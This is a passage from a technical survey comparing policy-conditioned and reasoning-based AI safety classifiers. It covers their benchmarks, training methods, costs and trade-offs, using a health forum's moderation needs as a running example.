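DynaGuard is relevant here because its training included reinforcement learning. Hoover and colleagues started with Qwen3 models that could already follow instructions. They fine-tuned them on 80,000 supervised examples, half from DynaBench's training set and half from ordinary safety datasets, then trained them with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on 11,000 examples. A third of the supervised examples included reasoning. The rules in the test set did not appear in training.

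The 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard was trained from Qwen3-8B, but the deletion test compares it with Qwen3-4B. Showing that training eroded the model's use of the policy would require testing the same model before and after training. Hoover and colleagues made that comparison on DynaBench, where F1 rose from 60.7% for Qwen3-8B to 73.1% for DynaGuard-8B. This shows that training helped the model find violations of new rules, but not whether it stops flagging content when the rule is deleted.

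The deletion test also covers different cases for different models. A label can change to "safe" only if it was "unsafe" before, and Qwen3-4B rarely flagged anything. Its accuracy and F1 imply that it caught only about one violation in five, so its 64% is probably based on fewer than 40 cases. DynaGuard-8B caught about half of the violations. Qwen3-4B may have flagged only the clearest violations, where the effect of removing a rule is easiest to see.

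*LPG* provides some evidence from models with the same base. It shuffles half of the policies in DynaBench and deletes the broken rules from 30% of the violations, so those cases become "safe". The rates below are calculated from the reported accuracy and F1, assuming that exactly 30% of the violations changed label.

| Model | Violations flagged | Permitted content flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20% | 14% |
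| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 62% | 34% |
| DynaGuard-4B | 67% | 44% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 53% | 19% |
| LPG-4B | 58% | 20% |

With thinking mode off, Qwen3-4B flagged violations hardly more often than permitted content, so training could not have made it much worse at telling them apart. DynaGuard-4B separated the two better but raised many false alarms. With thinking mode on, Qwen3-4B did slightly better than DynaGuard-4B. The *LPG* paper classes DynaGuard as a non-reasoning model, but it also has a reasoning mode, which might narrow that gap.

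The failure on deleted rules looks real, but the evidence does not show that fine-tuning caused it. It also matters that Li, Zhao and Xiao were arguing for a rival system. Their LPG-4B and the older DynaGuard-8B have almost the same rates in the table. A fairer test would delete the rules from the policies given to Qwen3-8B and DynaGuard-8B, and count only violations that both models had flagged before the deletion.

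A separate group also found that DynaGuard's accuracy depends heavily on the test. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that DynaGuard-8B scored 80.1% on DynaBench but only 64.1% on the group's own AdaptiveSafety test, where giving every case the same label scores 50%. In some AdaptiveSafety cases, researchers changed the policy but kept the content. But the test also consists largely of records of AI agents using tools, so the unfamiliar content may explain part of the drop.

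### Equivalent rewrites and lenient policies

Weng and colleagues tested smaller changes than deleting a rule, using their certified rewrites, which keep the policy's meaning. In the table below, excess flips are the share of labels that a rewrite changed minus the share that a plain rerun changed.

The results include GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI that the researchers added to their main set of four cheaper ones.

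| Model | Changed by a rerun | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, exceptions moved | Changed by a switch from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

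Rewriting the policy changed about 8% of GPT-5.4-mini's labels, but most of these changes also occur when the policy stays the same. Without subtracting these background changes, the model would look almost as unstable as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. After the switch to a lenient policy, nearly all the label changes were in the right direction, although a model can still change too many labels or too few.

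Of GPT-5.6 Sol's label changes, 31% came on clear cases after equivalent rewrites. Weng and colleagues count these as failures and rate the model "fragile". That seems harsh, because the rewrites changed no more labels than plain reruns did, so the changes may be random variation. Random variation is still a problem for a forum, but it has a different remedy, such as taking the majority label from several runs.

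The ranking of models also depended on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini had the fewest excess flips of the four cheaper models under the main policy and the most under another. A forum should therefore run the test with its own rules. It should also test its own classifier, because all five models here were general-purpose and had not been trained on policy labels in the ways described above.

### Fixed notions of safety

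Switching to a lenient policy changed many labels in that study, but Alloula and colleagues found much weaker responses when a new policy contradicted what models usually treat as safe. Ten of their 13 models were general-purpose and three were safety classifiers. The researchers wrote two variants of their policy:

- **Changed subjects.** Any mention of self-harm is safe, and any mention of sexual content is unsafe.
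- **Stricter policy.** Any mention of a sensitive subject is unsafe, even a request for self-harm support.

On prompts in four languages, the models changed an average of 5% of their labels but should have changed more than 15%. Accuracy fell by up to 0.15.

The two studies can both be right. About half of the cases that Weng and colleagues drew from their main dataset were ambiguous, and a model may have no strong tendency to label those one way or the other. Alloula and colleagues instead asked models to set aside strong tendencies on whole subjects.

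Another test used an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. Most models followed it almost perfectly, but some still flagged ordinary harmful content that had nothing to do with sport. Anthropic's Claude models and Cohere's Tiny Aya got 15% to 45% of those cases wrong, and the safety classifiers Llama Guard and Nemotron also did poorly. Safety training had apparently given these models a notion of "unsafe" that the policy could not fully replace.

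When the researchers renamed the two labels "1" and "2" and removed every mention of safety, the models changed more than twice as many classifications in response to the new policies. They still changed too few, but the improvement suggests that misunderstanding the rules was not the main problem.

The forum can diagnose its classifier the same way. If the classifier follows a new rule when the labels are 1 and 2 but not when they are "allowed" and "violation", it can apply the rule, but its learned associations with those words override it. In that case, further training would help more than clearer wording of the rule.

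### Policies that change the correct label

Training on many policies is one way to weaken those habits. Hoover and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3-4B trained on different data. WildGuard is an ordinary safety benchmark, and the DynaBench test uses rules not seen in training.

| Training | WildGuard F1 | DynaBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 26.7% |
| Safety data, supervised then GRPO | 79.6% | 33.3% |
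| DynaBench data, supervised on labels only | 53.2% | 75.9% |
| DynaBench data, supervised with reasoning, then GRPO | 68.0% | 75.4% |

Training on ordinary safety data nearly doubled the WildGuard score but hardly helped the classifier apply new rules. Training on varied policies did help with new rules, and supervised fine-tuning on labels was enough to produce that gain. Adding reasoning and GRPO raised only the WildGuard score.

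Training on varied policies from one area may not help a classifier apply policies from another. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding policies from the training split of PolicyGuardBench raised a small classifier's score on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3, but the gains on DynaBench and a third benchmark were minor.

Even when the training policies vary, a classifier may also be able to label content correctly without applying them. In DynaBench, a language model wrote each dialogue to fit a particular policy, so a classifier can learn what misbehaviour usually sounds like. The rule lists in GSPR and LPG vary, but they always include the rule that the content breaks. If no training example shows the same content becoming permitted when that rule is removed, training does little to teach the classifier to check whether the rule is present.

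Counterfactual policies close this gap by giving the same content different correct labels, as CoPE's training data does. To keep such data clean, the *SingGuard* (2026) researchers relabel the content under the new policy after editing the rules, then check that any "unsafe" label matches a rule still on the list. If the check fails, they discard the example or revise the rule.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) trains an image classifier on pairs of examples that share the same image and type of risk but have different policies, one that blocks the image and one that permits it. The training combines the usual loss on labels with a comparison loss that pushes the model to distinguish between the two policies. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 76.9 on the paper's tests, higher than the other models compared.

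Feng and colleagues made counterfactual examples by changing either the agent's actions or a permission or exception in the policy, while leaving the other part of the input unchanged. They also reordered and renumbered the rules. They started from Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a classifier with fixed categories that caught 2% of violations on DynaBench. After training, their 8-billion-parameter model, AdaGuard, caught 75%. A classifier built for fixed categories can evidently learn to apply new rules, although some of this ability came from single-policy examples, not just the counterfactual ones.

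### Naming the broken rule

A classifier that must name the broken rule is less able to rely on a general impression of harm. Li, Zhao and Xiao train LPG to output either "safe", or "unsafe" and the numbers of the broken rules. They shuffle the list of rules during training so that a number has no fixed meaning and the model has to find the rule in the list each time.

LPG is trained without reinforcement, by supervised learning to copy a teacher model's answers and internal states. Its accuracy fell from 73.9% on the original version of DynaBench to 72.2% on the altered version, while DynaGuard-4B's fell from 71.8% to 59.5%. But the published ablations don't show how much naming the rule contributed, because they vary the training losses and the amount of hidden reasoning but always keep the rule numbers.

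Feng and colleagues built the rule numbers into a reinforcement reward. Suppose a forum member writes, "Take two a night. I'll sell you a box." This breaks Rule 1 on doses and Rule 3 on sales. Leaving aside a small penalty for length, their formula gives these rewards:

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rules 1 and 3 | 1 |
| Rules 3 and 1, in the wrong order | 0.88 |
| Rules 1, 2 and 3 | 0.50 |
| Rule 1 only | 0.33 |
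| No rule broken | −0.50 |
| A rule that is not in the policy | −1 |

A reward based only on the label would give the first four outputs the same score. This reward is higher when the list of rules is complete, and it penalizes a missing rule slightly more than an extra one. If the forum deletes Rule 1, an output that still cites it scores −1.

However, most of AdaGuard's ability was already present after supervised fine-tuning, and the reinforcement stage added little. The share of cases in which the largest model gave exactly the right set of rules rose from 76.2% to 77.1% on AdaptiveSafety and from 67.4% to 70.7% on DynaBench. For the 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AdaptiveSafety fell from 89.9% to 89.3%. These differences are uncertain because the evaluation code also changed between the two stages.

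### Reinforcement under different policies

In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement fine-tuning does less damage than supervised fine-tuning to a classifier's ability to apply the policy it is given. Their method, SafeGuard-VL, uses GRPO and rewards labels that are correct under the policy in the prompt. They applied five policies to the same images, from L1, which permits everything, to L5, which forbids even a kiss.

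In one experiment, they trained the model under a single policy and tested it under all five. The scores are accuracy for L1 and F1 for the others:

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Supervised on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement on L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Supervised on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
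| Reinforcement on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

Supervised training on L1 made the model answer "safe" every time. Reinforcement avoided this, but mainly because it changed the model so little. After reinforcement training on a policy under which every image is safe, the model still labelled half of the images unsafe.

The researchers also compared the two methods on a larger existing training set. The supervised classifier scored 32.8 overall on the five policies and the reinforcement-trained one scored 45.6, both below the untrained model's 48.7. Reinforcement raised the score on a separate test of unsafe images from 41.7 to 62.4, so the model got better at recognising harmful images but not at following different policies.

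Adding edited images raised the five-policy score to 49.4. In these pairs, an image-editing model removes only the offending detail, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. The result is less than one point above the untrained model, on a benchmark with only about 60 pairs of images. (The reported overall scores do not equal the averages of the five policies, but those averages put the models in the same order.)

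Edited images teach a classifier to notice small changes in the content, and a similar method could teach it to notice changes in the policy. The forum could show it the leaflet post once with Rule 1 and once without, and reward it only if it answers "violation" the first time and "allowed" the second. Whitehouse and colleagues also used a joint reward, for judging pairs of responses, but a judge could gain from theirs by sticking to one response. Here, a classifier that ignores the policy earns nothing, because it gives the same label twice and one of the two is always wrong. If each label were rewarded separately, it would still get half of the maximum reward. However, under GRPO, a classifier that never gets both labels right would learn nothing from the joint reward, because every reward would be zero. Training might therefore have to begin with separate rewards.

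## When is a reasoning classifier worth its cost?

A classifier that reasons in writing before each label can take 40 to 150 times as long as one that outputs the label directly. The health forum's classifier would spend that extra time on every post, including the many that obviously break no rule. OpenAI's results suggest that the extra time is sometimes justified, but other researchers have since matched the performance of reasoning classifiers using much smaller models that only output a label.

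### How well gpt-oss-safeguard labels content

OpenAI's main test gives the model several policies at once and a text to label under each of them. An answer counts as accurate only if every label is right, which makes the scores look low. If a model is right 86% of the time under each of five policies, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right 47% of the time. OpenAI does not report how many policies the test used.

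The table also gives F1 on two public datasets: a moderation set that OpenAI released in 2022, and ToxicChat, which contains users' messages to a chatbot. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard from the two general-purpose gpt-oss models, and gpt-5-thinking is a larger general-purpose model.

| Model | Right under every policy | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
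| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

Training raised the multi-policy score by 13.8 points for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller one, but raised F1 on the public sets by only 2.5 to 4.2 points. The scoring explains part of the difference. With five policies, an improvement from 80% to 86% on each label would lift the multi-policy score from 33% to 47%. The models may also have trained on the policies used in the multi-policy test, which is internal. OpenAI does not state whether they did. The forum can't tell from these figures how well the model would apply the forum's own rules.

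The larger model was hardly better than the smaller one, so the forum could start with the cheaper of the two. OpenAI gives no test size or margin of error for the multi-policy scores, so the smaller model's 0.4-point lead over gpt-5-thinking may be due to chance.

OpenAI recommends reasoning for nuanced subjects that smaller classifiers handle badly, but it also says a dedicated classifier may perform better on more complex risks. Both recommendations can hold because the choice depends on the number of labels. Reasoning suits a difficult subject with few labelled examples, while a dedicated classifier suits one with tens of thousands. OpenAI publishes no figures comparing the two approaches.

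Independent tests of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b show mixed results. In *BELLS-O* (2026), it detected an average of 89% of harmful AI responses across 11 categories, compared with 95% for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a fixed-category classifier, in its strict mode. These rates leave out false alarms, which a strict mode probably makes more common. *PAM* (2025), a paper on a competing kind of filter, reports F1 scores between 0.69 and 0.93 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on various safety benchmarks.

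In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) added policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Fast filters before slow reasoning

OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard takes so much time and compute that it is hard to run on all of a platform's content. For biology and self-harm in its own products, OpenAI uses small, high-recall classifiers to pick out relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that content. OpenAI sometimes runs the review in the background so that users don't have to wait, and it can still intervene if it finds a violation. Safety reasoning still took up to 16% of total compute in some of the launches before October 2025.

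Timings from Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, give a sense of what a filter saves. On one graphics processor, Llama Guard 3 took 0.11 seconds per query to output a label, and the reasoning classifier GuardReasoner-8B took 4.4 seconds. At those speeds, running the reasoning classifier on 100,000 forum posts would take 122 hours of processor time. If the fast classifier checked every post and passed on 10%, the total would be about 15 hours. (Processing many posts at once would reduce both figures.)

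A filter lowers recall, because the reasoning classifier never receives the violations that the filter misses. If the filter forwards 98% of violations and the reasoning classifier catches 90% of those, together they catch about 88% of all violations.

The filter can also limit how quickly the forum changes its rules. Suppose staff trained it to find dose recommendations, and the forum then bans offers to sell medicines. The reasoning classifier could apply the new rule at once, but the filter would not pass it those offers. A filter that selects every post about medicines would still work after the change. OpenAI's filters select by subject in this way.

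### Does the reasoning improve the labels?

GuardReasoner's public training set contains 127,465 examples, each with a label and written reasoning. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) used it to train two versions of the same small Llama model, one to write the reasoning and then the label, and the other to output only the label. Both versions used the same data and training schedule, and Na trained each with three random seeds. Na also trained LeanGuard, a classifier built on an encoder, which reads the whole text at once and generates no text.

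The table gives average F1 on 13 public test sets of harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals:

| Model | With reasoning | Label only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1.2 billion parameters | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5, 0.2 billion | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| GuardReasoner-1B, as released | 82.05 | – |
| LeanGuard, 0.4 billion | – | 82.90 |

Reasoning made no measurable difference to the Llama model and made the T5 model much worse. LeanGuard slightly outscored GuardReasoner-1B while using about a hundredth of the computation.

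The Llama comparison is the best evidence here because only the reasoning varied. Na draws the same conclusion for models with 3 billion parameters, but at that size the paper only compares the released GuardReasoner with LeanGuard. The experiment also tests supervised fine-tuning on another model's reasoning, and a model that learns by reinforcement from its own reasoning might benefit more.

Na argues that GuardReasoner chooses its label before it reasons. When Na sampled the reasoning again and took a majority vote, the label changed on only 5% of inputs, but a model that reasons soundly would also keep reaching the same label. A simple classifier trained to read the label from the model's internal states gives better evidence of an early decision. On average, it was as confident early in the reasoning as at the end. The reasoning could still have changed the label on a few difficult posts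 without affecting that average.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) makes a similar case for content with images. ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter model, reads a prompt, an AI model's response and sometimes an image, and returns a probability of harm without generating text. Its training data came from GuardReasoner-VL, a reasoning classifier trained partly by reinforcement, but Na removed the reasoning.

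| Model | Harmful responses (F1) | Harmful prompts (F1) | Time per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResponseGuard, 2 billion | 77.3 | 75.9 | 0.07 s |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 3 billion | 76.6 | 78.7 | 10.1 s |

ResponseGuard did slightly better on responses but worse on prompts, mostly because of two sets of images. The models differ in more than their reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. ResponseGuard is fast enough to check an answer after every sentence, and it stopped 95% of harmful answers before they were finished. At the same setting, it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers, which few services would accept.

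### What fixed-category benchmarks leave out

LeanGuard receives a prompt and a response but no policy. If the forum deleted Rule 2, LeanGuard's labels would stay the same until staff retrained it. This limitation doesn't lower its scores on the 13 test sets, because they use familiar kinds of harm and the rules stay the same between training and testing. Results on these sets can show that reasoning is unnecessary for recognizing those harms, but not how much it helps to read a new policy. Na accepts part of this point and expects reasoning to help with multi-step policies and rules that interact.

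Li and colleagues make a more relevant comparison in their work on LPG, the classifier that names the broken rules. On their altered version of DynaBench, which shuffles the rules and deletes some of them, a model trained to answer directly was 68.1% accurate, while a model trained with written reasoning reached about 73.1%. Reasoning therefore seems to add about 5 points of accuracy when the classifier has to check which rules are present.

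Hoover and colleagues found no such benefit on the original DynaBench, where training on labels alone worked as well as adding reasoning and GRPO. The deleted and shuffled rules may explain the difference, but the two groups also used different training data. Researchers could test this by repeating Na's experiment with a policy in every prompt, including pairs of policies under which the same post gets opposite labels.

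A classifier can also read a policy without writing any reasoning. CoPE, for example, outputs only 0 or 1. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes Shieldstral, a model with 3 billion parameters that takes the full policy, a question and a post, and returns a score for each label. If such a model followed policy changes reliably, the forum could change its rules without retraining the model or paying for written reasoning.

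### When almost every probability is 0 or 1

Written reasoning also makes the threshold less useful, because it pushes the label probabilities towards 0 and 1. Once the model has written "so this breaks Rule 1", it will almost certainly output the label "violation", even if its argument was doubtful. The probability then measures how well the label fits the written conclusion, not how likely the post is to break the rule.

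In Na's tests, 99.8% of GuardReasoner-VL's scores were at 0 or 1. Suppose the forum's classifier flags 60 of 1,000 posts, 40 of them correctly, and gives all 60 a score of 1. The 20 false alarms are 2.1% of the 950 harmless posts. If the forum wants to flag at most 1% of harmless posts, changing the threshold won't help, because every threshold flags either all 60 posts or none. Rescaling the scores won't help either, because it can't separate posts with the same score.

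When Na limited false alarms to 1% of harmless content, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful content and the reasoning classifier caught 10.1%. The two classifiers had almost the same F1 score, so a forum that must keep false alarms rare could choose the wrong one if it looked only at F1.

Liu and colleagues tried two remedies at Meta. One is to sample several rollouts and average their probabilities:

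> P(violation | input) ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to "violation" after the reasoning in rollout i. If five of eight rollouts for the leaflet post give 0.99 and three give 0.01, the average is 0.62. A single rollout would have given either 0.99 or 0.01 and hidden the model's uncertainty.

On one of Meta's tasks, averaging four rollouts raised recall at 90% precision by 0.05 over a single answer generated without randomness. Using 32 rollouts gave no further gain. A single rollout with randomness already gained 0.03, so averaging itself seems to add only about 0.02, and it takes four times the compute to generate the answer. Averaging also helps only when rollouts disagree. When Na resampled GuardReasoner-VL's reasoning, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed, so most averages would stay close to 0 or 1.

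The other remedy is to have the classifier answer narrower questions and then decide a second time. On one task, Liu and colleagues report that this raised recall at 90% precision from 0.05 to 0.59. For the leaflet post, the questions could be whether the writer recommends a dose and whether that dose differs from the leaflet's. This adds only a few words to each answer. Liu and colleagues did not test averaging on the same task, so it is unclear which remedy works better.

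### Reasoning without writing

Some researchers try to keep the benefit of reasoning without generating the reasoning text. A language model normally converts its internal state into a word and reads that word back before producing the next one. In hidden-state reasoning, also called latent reasoning, the model does the intermediate reasoning in its internal states and writes only the result.

Sai and colleagues trained their classifier, CoLaGuard, to write its reasoning. They then replaced the written steps one at a time until six hidden steps remained, each passing the internal state directly to the next. LPG has ten such steps, four for the user's intent and six for the policy.

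*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LR-GUARD, a classifier that learned from ARBITER. ARBITER writes a case for "safe", a case for "unsafe" and a comparison. LR-GUARD adds 32 trained placeholders for these three parts to the prompt and processes them all in one pass, rather than one after another.

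| Classifier | Time per item | Compared with | Time with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLaGuard-8B | 0.34 s | GuardReasoner-8B | 4.4 s |
| LPG-4B | 0.75 s | Qwen3-4B, thinking | 8.4 s |
| LR-GUARD | 0.51 s | ARBITER | 9.8 s |

The researchers used different hardware and tests, so only the times within a row are comparable. The faster systems lost little accuracy. CoLaGuard's average F1 was 83.78, compared with 83.77 for a version of GuardReasoner trained only by supervised fine-tuning. LR-GUARD beat ARBITER in six of nine tests. LPG was 0.9 points less accurate than the same system with written reasoning, but nearly five times as fast.

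The hidden steps are less clearly needed for familiar kinds of harm. CoLaGuard's F1 fell to 80.92 when Sai and colleagues skipped them, but they had trained the model to use those steps, so the drop does not show that a model trained without them would do worse. They also report a lead of 8.2 points over Llama Guard 3, but that model had different training data, and LeanGuard's results suggest that a label-only model trained on GuardReasoner's data would close much of the gap. The evidence for hidden steps is stronger when policies change, because LPG's hidden steps added 4 points over direct answers on the altered DynaBench.

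Leaving out written reasoning weakens the explanation most. CoLaGuard outputs only labels, and Sai and colleagues warn that biases learned from its training examples may be harder to detect than in a model that writes its reasoning. LPG names the broken rules, so a member would learn that the post broke Rule 1 but not which words broke it. LR-GUARD quotes the phrases that make a prompt unsafe.

LR-GUARD can also write out its reasoning on request. A separate component reads the saved internal states and generates the text, which raises the total time to 2.8 seconds. Islam and colleagues trained this component to reproduce ARBITER's reasoning. One annotator checked 100 examples and found that most preserved the meaning of all three parts.

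That check measures how well the text matches ARBITER's reasoning, not whether the text describes how LR-GUARD chose the label. The hidden states themselves do influence the label, since replacing them with states from an example with the opposite label generally made the model less confident in the correct answer. A useful next test would be to repeat this replacement and see whether the written reasoning changes along with the label.

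### Choosing a classifier for the forum

The choice depends mainly on how often the rules change, how many labels the forum has and how many posts it must check:

| Situation | Classifier to try first |
|---|---|
| Stable rules, tens of thousands of good labels, many posts | A small classifier trained on the labels |
| Frequent but simple rule changes, many posts | A policy-conditioned classifier without written reasoning |
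| New or intricate rules, few labels, time to wait | A reasoning classifier |
| Intricate rules, many posts | A fast filter by subject, then a reasoning classifier |

If the forum can collect a few hundred expert labels, reinforcement fine-tuning may improve the reasoning classifier, as it did at Meta. If false alarms must be very rare, a classifier that outputs a score directly has an advantage even when its F1 is no higher.

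Even if the forum needs explanations, it could use a fast classifier to label posts without reasoning, and generate an explanation only when it removes a post or a member appeals. Na suggests this arrangement for audits. The forum should not present such an explanation to members as a record of how the classifier reached the label.

The forum can measure the value of reasoning on its own posts without labelling many of them. It could run a fast classifier and a reasoning classifier on the same 2,000 posts and send experts only the posts where they disagree. If there are only two labels, exactly one classifier is right about each of these posts. If they disagree on 100 and the reasoning classifier is right about 70, it gets 40 more posts right, a gain of 2 percentage points in accuracy. The forum should repeat the test after changing a rule, because the accuracy gap may be much wider if the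 fast classifier was trained only on the old rules.
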